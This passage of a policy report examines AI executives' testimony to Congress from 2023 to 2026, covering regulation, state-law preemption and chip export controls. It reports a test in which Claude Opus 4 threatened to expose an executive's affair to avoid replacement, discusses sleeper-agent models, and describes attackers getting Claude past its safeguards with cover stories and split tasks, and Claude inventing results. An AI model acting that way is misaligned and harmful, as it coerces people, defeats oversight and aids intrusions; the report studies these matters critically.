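Cantwell asked the witnesses, yes or no, whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later explained that a bad standard could set the industry back, and that companies should work out the right ones before a government body adopted them. Smith also thought that industry usually creates standards first, so he and Altman disagreed less than their short answers suggest.

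Altman was more supportive of NIST in writing. He told Cantwell that NIST could improve the science of testing, give companies a common vocabulary for safety, and help reconcile the different risk rules countries were proposing. He also called OpenAI's work with the AI Safety Institute a good model for "voluntary partnership".

Altman listed "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" among the things America needed to stay ahead of China, along with infrastructure and a spirit of innovation. Taken literally, the phrase would rule out almost any compulsory test, since testing takes time. Amodei had accepted in 2023 that his own proposals might slow development. Altman didn't say how much delay he would accept in return for more safety.

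### Altman in 2023 and 2025

| Topic | May and June 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | A licence, which an agency could revoke, for models above a threshold of capabilities | A heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous" |
| Who regulates | A new agency, though he left this out of his written advice | One "light touch" federal framework, with no agency named |
| Tests before release | The government would require models to pass them | OpenAI runs its own and works voluntarily with the AI Safety Institute |
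| Outside checks | Compulsory independent audits | Outside testers are a "critical part" of OpenAI's own process |
| Technical standards | Part of the government's licensing system, with experts keeping them up to date | Industry works them out first, and government may adopt them later |
| State laws | Not part of his three-part plan | Fifty different sets of rules would be "quite bad" |
| China | A risk to consider when designing an agency | A main reason to avoid slowing companies down |
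| Arrival of AGI | Possibly a long time away | During Trump's term |

Altman still favoured testing and outside checks, but he no longer asked Congress to require them. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, may have made this easier by asking only about independent evaluations "done voluntarily". Altman agreed that such evaluations were useful and said outside testers had found problems OpenAI had missed.

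### Why he changed his position

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to getting an explanation. He asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said no, and that some policy was good but could easily go too far. "As I have learned more about how the world works," he said, he had become more afraid of that. He added that people get on an airplane without doing the safety testing themselves. It was an odd example for an opponent of approval before release, because a government regulator has to certify an aircraft design before an airline can fly passengers in it. Smith had used aviation in 2023 to argue for licences.

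OpenAI's account at the hearing did not include any particular event or study that had changed Altman's mind. The company had already set out much of the policy in a submission to the White House that March, so Altman was not improvising to please Cruz. The submission proposed that AI companies work voluntarily with the federal government and in return get relief from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures.

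Altman's position may have changed less than it seemed. In 2023 he wanted licences only for future models, and he warned even then that an agency might slow American companies and let China move ahead. A narrow licence for a few extremely capable systems might not be the heavy-handed process that Cruz described. But Altman did not draw this distinction in May 2025, although Schatz gave him a good opportunity.

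His forecast for AGI further weakens this defence. He had told Hirono in 2023 that licensing was for the period approaching AGI. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI before Trump's term ended in January 2029. If he had still believed in the 2023 plan, this was the time to ask Congress to start writing it into law.

New evidence about danger doesn't explain the change either. Altman had given Ossoff two examples of abilities that would be grounds for a licence, and one was helping to create novel biological agents. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Helping to create a known threat is a lower bar than helping to create a novel one, but the evidence was moving towards Altman's threshold. A better argument for the change was that nobody knew how to run a licensing system.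 Smith told Cantwell in writing that even the industry lacked agreed ways to identify the most likely risks and test for them. This is a good reason to delay setting pass marks, though Altman had known in 2023 that the tests were immature.

The market had changed more since Altman testified in 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old and GPT-4 was clearly ahead of its competitors. By May 2025 more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and several companies had models about as good as OpenAI's. A licensing process that delayed every American developer by three months would not change their ranking, but it would help competitors outside the law's reach. DeepSeek had shown in January that a Chinese company could release a strong open-weight model, though Altman told Cruz that DeepSeek was "not a huge deal".

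The government had also changed. In 2023 Blumenthal and Graham had wanted to hear about licensing, whereas Cruz thought it would lead to European-style decline. OpenAI also needed the administration's help with permits, power and exports for Stargate. Wildeford's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Altman would have gained little by asking Cruz for an agency, and would have annoyed a powerful chairman.

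The new market and the new government together are the most convincing explanation, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell which mattered more. Politics alone would not explain why, in 2026 and under the same president, OpenAI again supported some mandatory rules while Altman continued to oppose approval before release.

### Microsoft's quieter reversal

In September 2023, Smith had gone further than Altman by endorsing a licensing framework that senators had already written. In May 2025, he agreed with Altman's answer about prior approval and added that "we have to be very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation.

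Smith accepted only part of Cruz's view. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked whether other countries would write their own AI standards if the United States had none. Smith said this had happened with privacy. Europe had passed laws, Congress had not, and most large American companies now followed the European rules at home because it was more efficient. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing," he told Young. He suggested combining Cruz's light approach with some kind of standards that other countries could support.

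At the end of the hearing, Smith also said that the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews and the like". He may have meant federal tests that would inform a company's decision about whether to release a product, without giving the government a veto. No senator asked him how a review differed from preapproval, or why he no longer wanted the licence he had supported 20 months earlier.

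Hickenlooper asked how Microsoft checked its Copilot assistants before release, and who outside the product teams took part. Smith described a safety board that Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI, a second board inside Microsoft, and teams that attacked the products to find weaknesses. These were real checks, but everyone he mentioned worked for one of the two companies. In 2023 Smith had wanted an independent agency to oversee release decisions.

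### What senators asked and did not ask

No senator mentioned Altman's licensing plan at the hearing or in the written questions to him that the Senate Commerce Committee printed. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said meeting Altman was a highlight and compared the witnesses to Edison.

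Some of this silence is easy to explain. Blumenthal and Hawley, who had built their framework partly on Altman's proposal, did not sit on the committee. Republicans agreed with his new position and had no reason to embarrass him. Most Democrats had given up on licensing too. Schatz said he didn't think anybody on his side of the room was proposing "European style preapproval". But Klobuchar, who had questioned Altman at the 2023 hearing, asked him in 2025 only whether he supported risk-based regulation. He said it made a lot of sense to him.

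Even a senator who opposed Altman's old licensing plan would have benefited from asking him about it. If he had learned something that made licensing look harmful, Congress needed to know it. If he had only responded to a changed market and a new president, senators could have given his next proposal less weight.

Democrats asked about OpenAI's structure. Three days before the hearing, the company had announced that its for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation and that the nonprofit would stay in control. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated and where the attorney general was reviewing the change, asked what had gone into the decision. Altman replied that the company had "never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything" and that the press had got most of the story wrong.

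This was true in a narrow sense. Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, the nonprofit would have survived as a well-funded charity, but the new corporation would have run the business. OpenAI dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Altman mentioned productive conversations with regulators, but he didn't tell Blunt Rochester that the company had planned to end the nonprofit's control.

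In more detailed written questions, Schatz reminded Altman of his 2023 Senate testimony, in which Altman had explained how OpenAI's structure would keep it true to its mission. Schatz did not bring up the part of that testimony about licences. He understood the cap on investors' profits to be partly a way of supporting people who lost their jobs to AI, and he asked whether OpenAI would still support them once it removed the cap. Altman described the new structure and said AI would make people more productive, but he made no commitment to displaced workers.

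Schatz also asked whether OpenAI still stood by the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House. Altman answered that the company continued to "prioritize" safe, secure and transparent development, but did not directly say yes. Asked next about the commitments companies had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, he said plainly that OpenAI remained committed to them. The contrast suggests that he avoided endorsing anything associated with Biden, though he may only have been reluctant to confirm every detail of the older list.

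### The ban on state AI laws

Cruz closed the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a "10-year learning period" for state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant but said that one light federal approach "sounds great to me". The others broadly agreed. Smith added that many details still needed work.

Three days later, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulated AI models and systems, as part of Trump's large tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill on 22 May. It contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones and did not require Congress to write any during the ten years, so it would have given the companies only half of what the witnesses had endorsed.

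Cruz had told the hearing that Congress enacted a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, and offered this as a model. The original moratorium lasted three years, although Congress kept extending it. It only stopped states from taxing internet access and from singling out online commerce for special taxes. The AI ban would have covered a much wider range of laws, including ones meant to protect people from harm.

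Senate rules for budget bills require each provision to have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. State officials from both parties objected, including 17 Republican governors. Blackburn worried about a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. She abandoned the deal a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak.

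On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed and the result was clear. Many Republicans still wanted preemption in some form. But the vote showed that senators would not take away the states' powers without putting something in their place.

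### Preemption after the vote

Cruz introduced his promised sandbox bill that September. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules while officials watch the results. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company could ask the White House science office for a two-year exemption from federal regulations that hindered an AI product. The company would have to explain how it would manage the risks, and could renew the exemption for a total of up to ten years.

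The bill was narrower than Cruz had suggested in May, when he said it would prevent "needless state overregulation". It would have exempted companies only from federal rules, so a developer with an exemption would still have had to follow state laws in California or Colorado. It would also have done little for OpenAI's main models, since no federal law required their approval. The companies most likely to benefit were those using AI in regulated fields such as medicine or aviation. The Senate did not vote on the bill in 2025.

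Republican leaders then tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against such laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

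A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The administration would have to persuade judges that a state law conflicted with the Constitution or existing federal law, and Congress had passed very little federal AI law. The order could still make a state legislature hesitate, because it created a risk of lawsuits and lost money.

By 2026, bill drafters were pairing preemption of state laws with federal duties for AI companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft on 4 June that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the suspension would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models" and that large developers would have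 to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The suspension is shorter and apparently narrower than the ban the Senate rejected.

The draft also included twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It combined the single federal framework that Altman wanted in 2025 with the compulsory audits he had wanted in 2023. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan, a fellow Democrat, was involved. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

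In September, Senate negotiators were considering stronger powers in a draft that would override state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block is milder than prior approval if companies may release a model unless officials step in. In practice the two could work similarly, since a company that expects officials to object will probably consult them first. To have state laws overridden, OpenAI and Microsoft might therefore have had to accept a process close to the one they had opposed in their testimony to Cruz. Congress had passed neither draft by early December 2026, and states could still make their own AI laws.

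## Anthropic on China and cyberattacks, US House, 2025

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. Seven weeks earlier, Altman and Smith had warned the Senate against requiring approval before release. Clark made a different argument about China, that the United States should keep advanced chips out of the country. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, also argued for this on 17 December, when he told two Homeland Security subcommittees how hackers had used the model for espionage. Both men had information that members could not easily get elsewhere.

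### Clark's forecast and his tests of DeepSeek

Clark's hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The other witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official who works at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Clark forecast that companies could build "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027 (House Select Committee on China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Later in the hearing he said Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" to arrive at the end of 2026. His forecast had shifted from what might be possible to what the company expected, much as Amodei's forecast about biological weapons became firmer during his 2023 hearing.

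No member asked how Clark arrived at the date or how anyone would recognise such a system. He defined the system only as a major advance on existing AI, which makes the forecast hard to check.

Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, asked the government to tighten export controls on chips, build up its capacity to test models, and use more AI itself. He wanted agencies to buy directly from AI companies and give every federal worker an AI assistant. This would have brought business to Anthropic, whose Claude Gov models were already in use across all 18 US intelligence agencies.

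The statement was more useful on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic had run some of its own safety tests on DeepSeek's R1 model, and found that both the January version and the May update were about six months behind the best American models at release. It also put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to the updated R1, which refused to answer four. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, so they were clearly more cautious but still answered about half.

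Clark gave a simpler account in his spoken testimony, telling Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, that DeepSeek tested its models for agreement with Communist Party doctrine and made no other safety interventions. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, then wrote in a question for the record that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. Clark's written answers of 10 September repeated the figures without pointing out that they contradicted her. The answers did add the qualification that R1's abilities did not create materially new national security risks.

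### Both parties on losing control of AI

Krishnamoorthi opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army". He said developers should not release any AI, American or Chinese, until people knew it was safe. He also said he was working on a bill requiring artificial general intelligence to follow human values and the law.

Clark described a test in which Anthropic had given its Claude Opus 4 model a job at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said models from every major AI company behaved similarly in such tests. He also said that Anthropic had set up an extreme situation and had not seen this behaviour in the real world.

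Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it, whereas nobody would know if Chinese models behaved the same way. Dunn then asked about models that behave well for months and then change. When Clark said that developers could build such "sleeper agents" and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a single model for them, Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

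His doubt was reasonable. Clark had told the committee that the United States could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China, yet the blackmail had come from American models. Publishing a problem helps other people work on it but doesn't fix it. In his written statement, Clark also conceded that some risks are hard to test for and concluded that this "underscores a need for trust in AI model developers", though the same difficulty could equally support outside inspection.

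Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research. Clark answered that nobody would want a system to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Beall said this is where the danger starts, and wanted the government to measure the risk of losing control in a classified testing programme. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI that then acted independently, and requested written answers because her time had run out. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the hearing the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence in the history of Congress. Members mostly did not ask what Anthropic should do differently.

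### Clark on compulsory tests and state laws

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should face compulsory third-party checks, even if these only verified that a company had followed its own standards. Clark said it was too early. He said government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year, and could then consider whether voluntary testing was enough.

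Two years after Amodei had asked the Senate for compulsory tests, his co-founder Clark asked for more time. On Clark's timetable, the tests would be ready in mid-2026, leaving Congress about six months to pass a law before the powerful systems arrived. He wanted Congress to make permanent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's new name for its AI Safety Institute. But Anthropic's agreement with the centre was voluntary, and Clark stressed in his written statement that the company kept "full autonomy" over releases.

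Clark was also inconsistent about whether safety conflicts with speed. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suggested that it does. Clark disagreed, saying that seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell more cars. But when Khanna raised mandatory checks, Clark said the question showed how hard it was to weigh safety against moving as quickly as possible.

Clark differed from Altman and Smith on state laws. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the proposed ban on state AI rules. Clark said a federal framework would be ideal, but that without one the country should keep the option of acting at the state level. The Senate removed the ban six days later.

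### The espionage campaign

Anthropic announced on 13 November 2025 that it had disrupted a campaign in which attackers used Claude to do most of the hacking. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

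The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) invited Amodei to testify, but Graham came instead. Eleven of the twelve footnotes in the committee's letter cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article about the same announcement. The committee knew about the incident almost entirely from Anthropic, the witness's employer.

Graham testified under oath alongside Royal Hansen of Google, Eddy Zervigon of the encryption company Quantum XChange, and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor. The printed record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains his fullest account. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and breached a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tasks and that one human operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team.

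He also acknowledged that Claude often made things up, including passwords and successes, so the operators had to check its results. People still approved the main steps, and the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic based its attribution on technical traces, the choice of targets, and the operators' hours, which matched Chinese working days, lunch breaks and public holidays. This is meaningful evidence, but a careful impostor could imitate some of it.

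Graham recommended that Congress give the government's testing of models a legal basis, that AI companies and the government exchange warnings about attacks faster, and that companies make their models available to people who defend networks. On the disclosure form for House witnesses, Graham (2025) listed Anthropic's testing agreements with the American and British governments and stated that neither involved payment. Defenders do need tools as fast as the attackers', though AI companies would also earn money by selling models to them.

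### Questions about Anthropic's responsibility

Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham said the group had hidden its location, split the job into parts that looked harmless, and told Claude the work was legitimate security testing. Magaziner thought a request to look for weaknesses should raise an immediate alarm.

This is difficult because honest security teams make the same request every day, and an alarm that stopped them would hurt the defenders Graham wanted to help. The company could instead check who is asking, as Smith had wanted cloud providers to do. Nobody asked Graham what Anthropic had known about these customers when it opened their accounts, or whether it should be liable for any of the damage.

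Magaziner then asked the witnesses what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards in commercial AI. Hansen described Google's voluntary security framework, and Magaziner's time ran out before Graham answered. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether software or a person had found the attack. Graham said automated detection had triggered a human investigation. Luttrell worried that the attackers might be watching how Anthropic fixed the problem, and Graham agreed that sophisticated groups were preparing for the next model.

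The chair, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, mostly thanked the company for its openness. Anthropic deserved some of the thanks, since it had publicised a failure of its safeguards when it could probably have kept quiet. Rewarding disclosure with friendly treatment may encourage other companies to report attacks, but it also makes members less likely to ask about negligence.

### An account that Congress could not check

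Only Anthropic had records of what the attackers asked Claude to do. The victims and the authorities it had notified presumably held other evidence, but Anthropic had not named the victims, and the committee did not call any of them to testify. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security he should thank for working with Anthropic, and Graham could not say. Dale Strong of Alabama asked how much the department and its cybersecurity agency could see of such incidents, and Graham was not familiar with that either. Members therefore did not learn at the hearing whether any agency had confirmed Anthropic's account.

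Graham's written statement described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies", but Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country", and Ogles said it was meant to undermine the United States. Coates had written that the targets were across the United States. Some of the companies may well have been American, but Graham had not said so, and he did not correct anyone.

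Several security researchers had doubted the report when it came out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that it described off-the-shelf techniques and gave no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let others recognise an attack. Toby Murray, a computer scientist, explained in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these traces other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

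Anthropic replied that it had shared the indicators privately. Graham told the House that the recipients included other leading AI companies. That would help those companies but not a hospital or bank that had not received the indicators, and it gave outside researchers nothing to examine. SC Media noted that the missing evidence did not show the claims were false, but said that statements from victims and confirmation by a government, among other things, would have made them more convincing.

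Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, doubted that Claude had been so cooperative. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he said he did not believe attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Graham's explanation that the group lied to Claude and divided up the work partly answers this objection. The figure of 80 to 90 percent remains hard to interpret because it depends on how one counts tasks, and a person who makes five decisions may contribute more than a program that sends thousands of routine requests.

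Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) originally overstated the attack's speed, describing thousands of requests per second. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that LeCun accused Anthropic of wanting open models regulated out of existence, a danger he had warned the Senate about in 2023. Anthropic did gain from a story that made Claude look powerful and China look threatening. But the incident involved a closed model on Anthropic's own servers, so it gave little support to the idea that closed models are safe.

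Other witnesses at the hearing gave some evidence that such an attack was plausible. Coates cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent did better than nine of ten security professionals at finding weaknesses in a live network. Hansen said Google had seen attackers deploy malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour as it ran, although his written statement described them only as "experimenting" with it. None of this confirms Anthropic's percentages or its attribution of the attack to China. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described further campaigns against multiple victims, including one by a state espionage operator. These cases fit Graham's warning, but they also rely on Anthropic's own reporting.

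A committee could have checked Anthropic's account without publishing anything sensitive by asking the FBI or the cybersecurity agency in a closed session whether they agreed with it. The House later held closed briefings with Anthropic, but these could not independently confirm the company's own account.

### Who gains from chip controls

Graham used the attack to defend export controls. He argued that the Chinese group had chosen Claude because American models were the best, and he attributed that lead to the restrictions on China's access to chips. Because the group used Claude, Anthropic could detect it and block its access. If Chinese developers had enough chips to build equally good models, he wrote, "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

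The point about visibility is sound, because Anthropic cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. But Graham also wrote that many existing models could soon support such an attack, and Clark had estimated that DeepSeek was only about six months behind. Controls might therefore give only a brief advantage at any particular level of hacking ability, even if China never caught up with the newest American models.

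Anthropic's main request to Congress had concerned chips. Two weeks before Graham's appearance, Tarun Chhabra told a Senate hearing on the company's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor in China's progress that the United States could control (Chhabra, 2025). Although he had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, he criticised that administration for acting too slowly.

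Anthropic stood to benefit from the chip controls. It did not offer Claude in China, so they cost it no sales there, and they held back developers that competed with it elsewhere. They may also have left more chips for American buyers. Clark told Krishnamoorthi that every leading AI company had underestimated its need for computing power for two and a half years. In June Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked him about conflicts of interest involving staff who had worked for the Biden administration or the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but not about chips. Clark said the company's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology. He described no procedure for handling conflicts.

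Nvidia had the opposite interest, but it had no witness at either hearing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had cost Nvidia much of its Chinese market and pushed China to develop its own chips, as Dally had predicted to the Senate in 2023. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the select committee, raised with Clark the related objection that controls might slow the spread of American technology. Clark answered that American companies could sell computing power around the world if their data centres were secure enough to keep it from rivals. Krishnamoorthi showed a chart of Nvidia's revenue rising after the controls began. This showed that the company could prosper under them, though it might have earned more without them.

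Anthropic's claims about chips, unlike its claims about the cyberattack, relied largely on published reports that anyone could check. In his September answers, Clark cited press reports that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. That was good evidence that China could not yet easily replace Nvidia. Clark also acknowledged that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six, which he attributed to chips that DeepSeek had probably bought before the government tightened the rules. Mahnken, who had no commercial interest in chips, supported controls but warned that they would not be enough, because the Chinese would improve with time. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024.

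Anthropic's position served its interests, but by December 2025 it also went against the wishes of Nvidia, an important supplier that had agreed in November to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Amodei had already put chips first among his recommendations in 2023.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration moved towards Nvidia's position in July 2025, when it reversed its April block on sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In his written answers, Clark said Anthropic was "very concerned". The H20 has less raw computing power than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, had asked in June whether ignoring memory was a fatal flaw in the original controls, and Clark had replied that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff.

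On 8 December, nine days before Graham testified, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Magaziner asked the hearing, "does anyone want to defend this decision?", and nobody did. Graham told Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, that Chinese laboratories with similar computing power could train models as good at hacking as American ones, or better. Graham did not criticise Trump, and his statement praised several of the administration's other AI policies. Ogles said the country had to work out which chips to share and which to hold back, but probably not in a public hearing.

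The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It would review applications to export the H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them as before. Nvidia said in February that the US government had approved small quantities, but that the company had not yet earned anything from them and did not know whether China would let them in. China's government had reason to limit the purchases because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

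Anthropic kept to its advice. In a written answer printed with the hearing record in 2026, Graham called keeping advanced computing power from authoritarian countries the "single most important structural safeguard" available. He later helped lead a closed House briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model. A participant told CyberScoop that members of both parties at the briefing focused on preserving the American lead in computing power. Anthropic had persuaded many legislators, but the administration controlled licences.

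## How legislators judged witnesses who were both expert and interested

The House committee that questioned Logan Graham knew almost nothing about the cyberattack except what Anthropic had told it. Other committees had more ways to test a company's evidence, and a few used them. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Others who testified | Questions about money | Checks on company claims | Follow-up | Use of the evidence |
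|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and IBM, US Senate, May 2023 | One academic critic | Altman's pay and shares, advertising | None at the hearing | Written questions from four senators | Blumenthal and Hawley took up licensing and added lawsuits |
| Anthropic, US Senate, July 2023 | Two academics | Google's stake | Nobody probed the biological study | Little | Their framework included export controls |
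| Microsoft and Nvidia, US Senate, September 2023 | One law professor | Microsoft's revenue in China | The two companies disagreed about chips | Hawley pressed Smith on children | The senators had already written the framework |
| Meta, US Senate, September 2023 | Two policy researchers | Meta's partnership with Alibaba | Nobody raised the Llama leak | Little | No clear effect |
| AI companies, House of Lords, 2023–24 | Academics, auditors, regulators and rival companies | Self-interest in the dispute over open models | A survey of regulators and 900 pages of written evidence | Uneven | The report backed compulsory tests but not licences |
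| Google and trade bodies, House of Lords, 2025–26 | Smaller AI firms and others | Payment for creators, investment figures | The committee compared answers with research | Persistent | The report opposed a copyright exception |
| Meta, Australian Senate, September 2024 | Amazon and Google also gave evidence | Mostly about data instead | A senator challenged the first answer | Persistent | The report asked for disclosure and payment |
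| OpenAI and Microsoft, US Senate, May 2025 | Two other companies | OpenAI's structure | None at the hearing | Little | The chair already held similar views |
| Anthropic, US House, June and December 2025 | A think tank, an advocacy group and other companies | Conflicts of interest among staff | No agency confirmed the attack at the hearing | Some | Many members favoured chip controls |

Legislators could mostly check a claim when someone outside the company had evidence and a reason to come forward. In the copyright dispute, the creative industries had both. In the dispute over open models, the companies exposed the weak points in one another's arguments. The Australian senators could use their own Facebook accounts as evidence. But the claims that mattered most for public safety were among the hardest to check, because only Anthropic had the results of its biological weapons study and the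 full record of what the hackers asked Claude to do.

Including an academic on the panel did not solve this problem. Bengio and Russell asked for stricter rules than Amodei did but couldn't assess his biological evidence. Fully independent computer scientists are also hard to find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper on industry influence over research, reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. A committee would do well to ask professors about past grants, though a grant doesn't make them repeat a company's views. In September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from another kind of witness, former industry insiders. They included William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI and no longer had to represent it.

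Members could also bring their own evidence. In May 2023, Hawley cited a new paper by researchers at MIT and Google, who had found that a language model could predict survey answers from the media people consumed. He asked Altman whether campaigns might use such predictions to manipulate voters, and Altman called this one of his greatest concerns, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. At the same hearing, Blumenthal suggested that independent laboratories publish scorecards for AI models, noting that NIST already tested the accuracy of facial recognition systems. Altman liked the idea. With such scorecards, senators could have compared a company's claims with independent measurements.

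Legislators asked some questions to make a point rather than to get information. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, assembled the transcripts of 16,130 congressional hearings from the two decades before ChatGPT, and note that members' questions are often "rhetorical, adversarial, or performative". Software could guess a questioner's party from the wording 59 percent of the time, only eight points better than always guessing the larger party, so partisanship explains only part of how members question witnesses. Cruz's question about a "heavy handed" approval process was performative, yet people later quoted Altman's answer as expert advice.

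### What members asked about money

Members asked about money quite often, but mainly about who owned a company or what its chief executive earned. Kennedy asked Altman about his pay, and Hawley asked Amodei about Google's investment. These facts are easy to understand and appeal to television audiences, but they are little help in working out who would gain from a particular rule.

No legislator asked Dally or Clark what export controls would cost or earn their companies. Baroness Harding came closer in the Lords when she asked whether the arguments for open and closed models were self-serving. A committee could go further by asking a witness which competitors would find a proposed rule hardest to meet, and whether the witness's company would accept the same rule for the product it sells today. Altman would have had to answer no to the second question in 2023, since he did not want existing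 models to require a license.

### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

Leach examined how ideas spread between witnesses and senators at the six hearings of Blumenthal's subcommittee. Working from recordings and transcripts, she marked passages, most about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. The political theorists Steven Lukes and Langdon Winner guided her choices. Lukes argues that powerful groups can shape what other people believe is in their own interest, and Winner argues that early decisions about a technology are the hardest to reverse.

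Her main text says at one point that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses:

| Leach's label | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Technology industry as well as academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no technology industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
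| State government | 1 |

These labels only loosely support her claim of overwhelming industry representation. Of the 21 witnesses, 11 had a current industry label, but they included Marcus and Bengio, who were not really there to defend the companies. Three of the eight plain industry witnesses ran start-ups and spoke about election deepfakes. OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia sent one witness each, all to the first three hearings. These five were still a majority of the nine witnesses at those hearings, where senators discussed general rules for AI. The absence of anyone testifying for a trade union or a consumer group is more revealing.

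Leach found that senators repeated three ideas put forward by industry witnesses. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. The second was that nobody can stop its development, so laws to limit its spread are pointless. The third, which she calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies must lead because their technology carries American values. In her view, these ideas made present harms seem worth accepting and critics seem unpatriotic.

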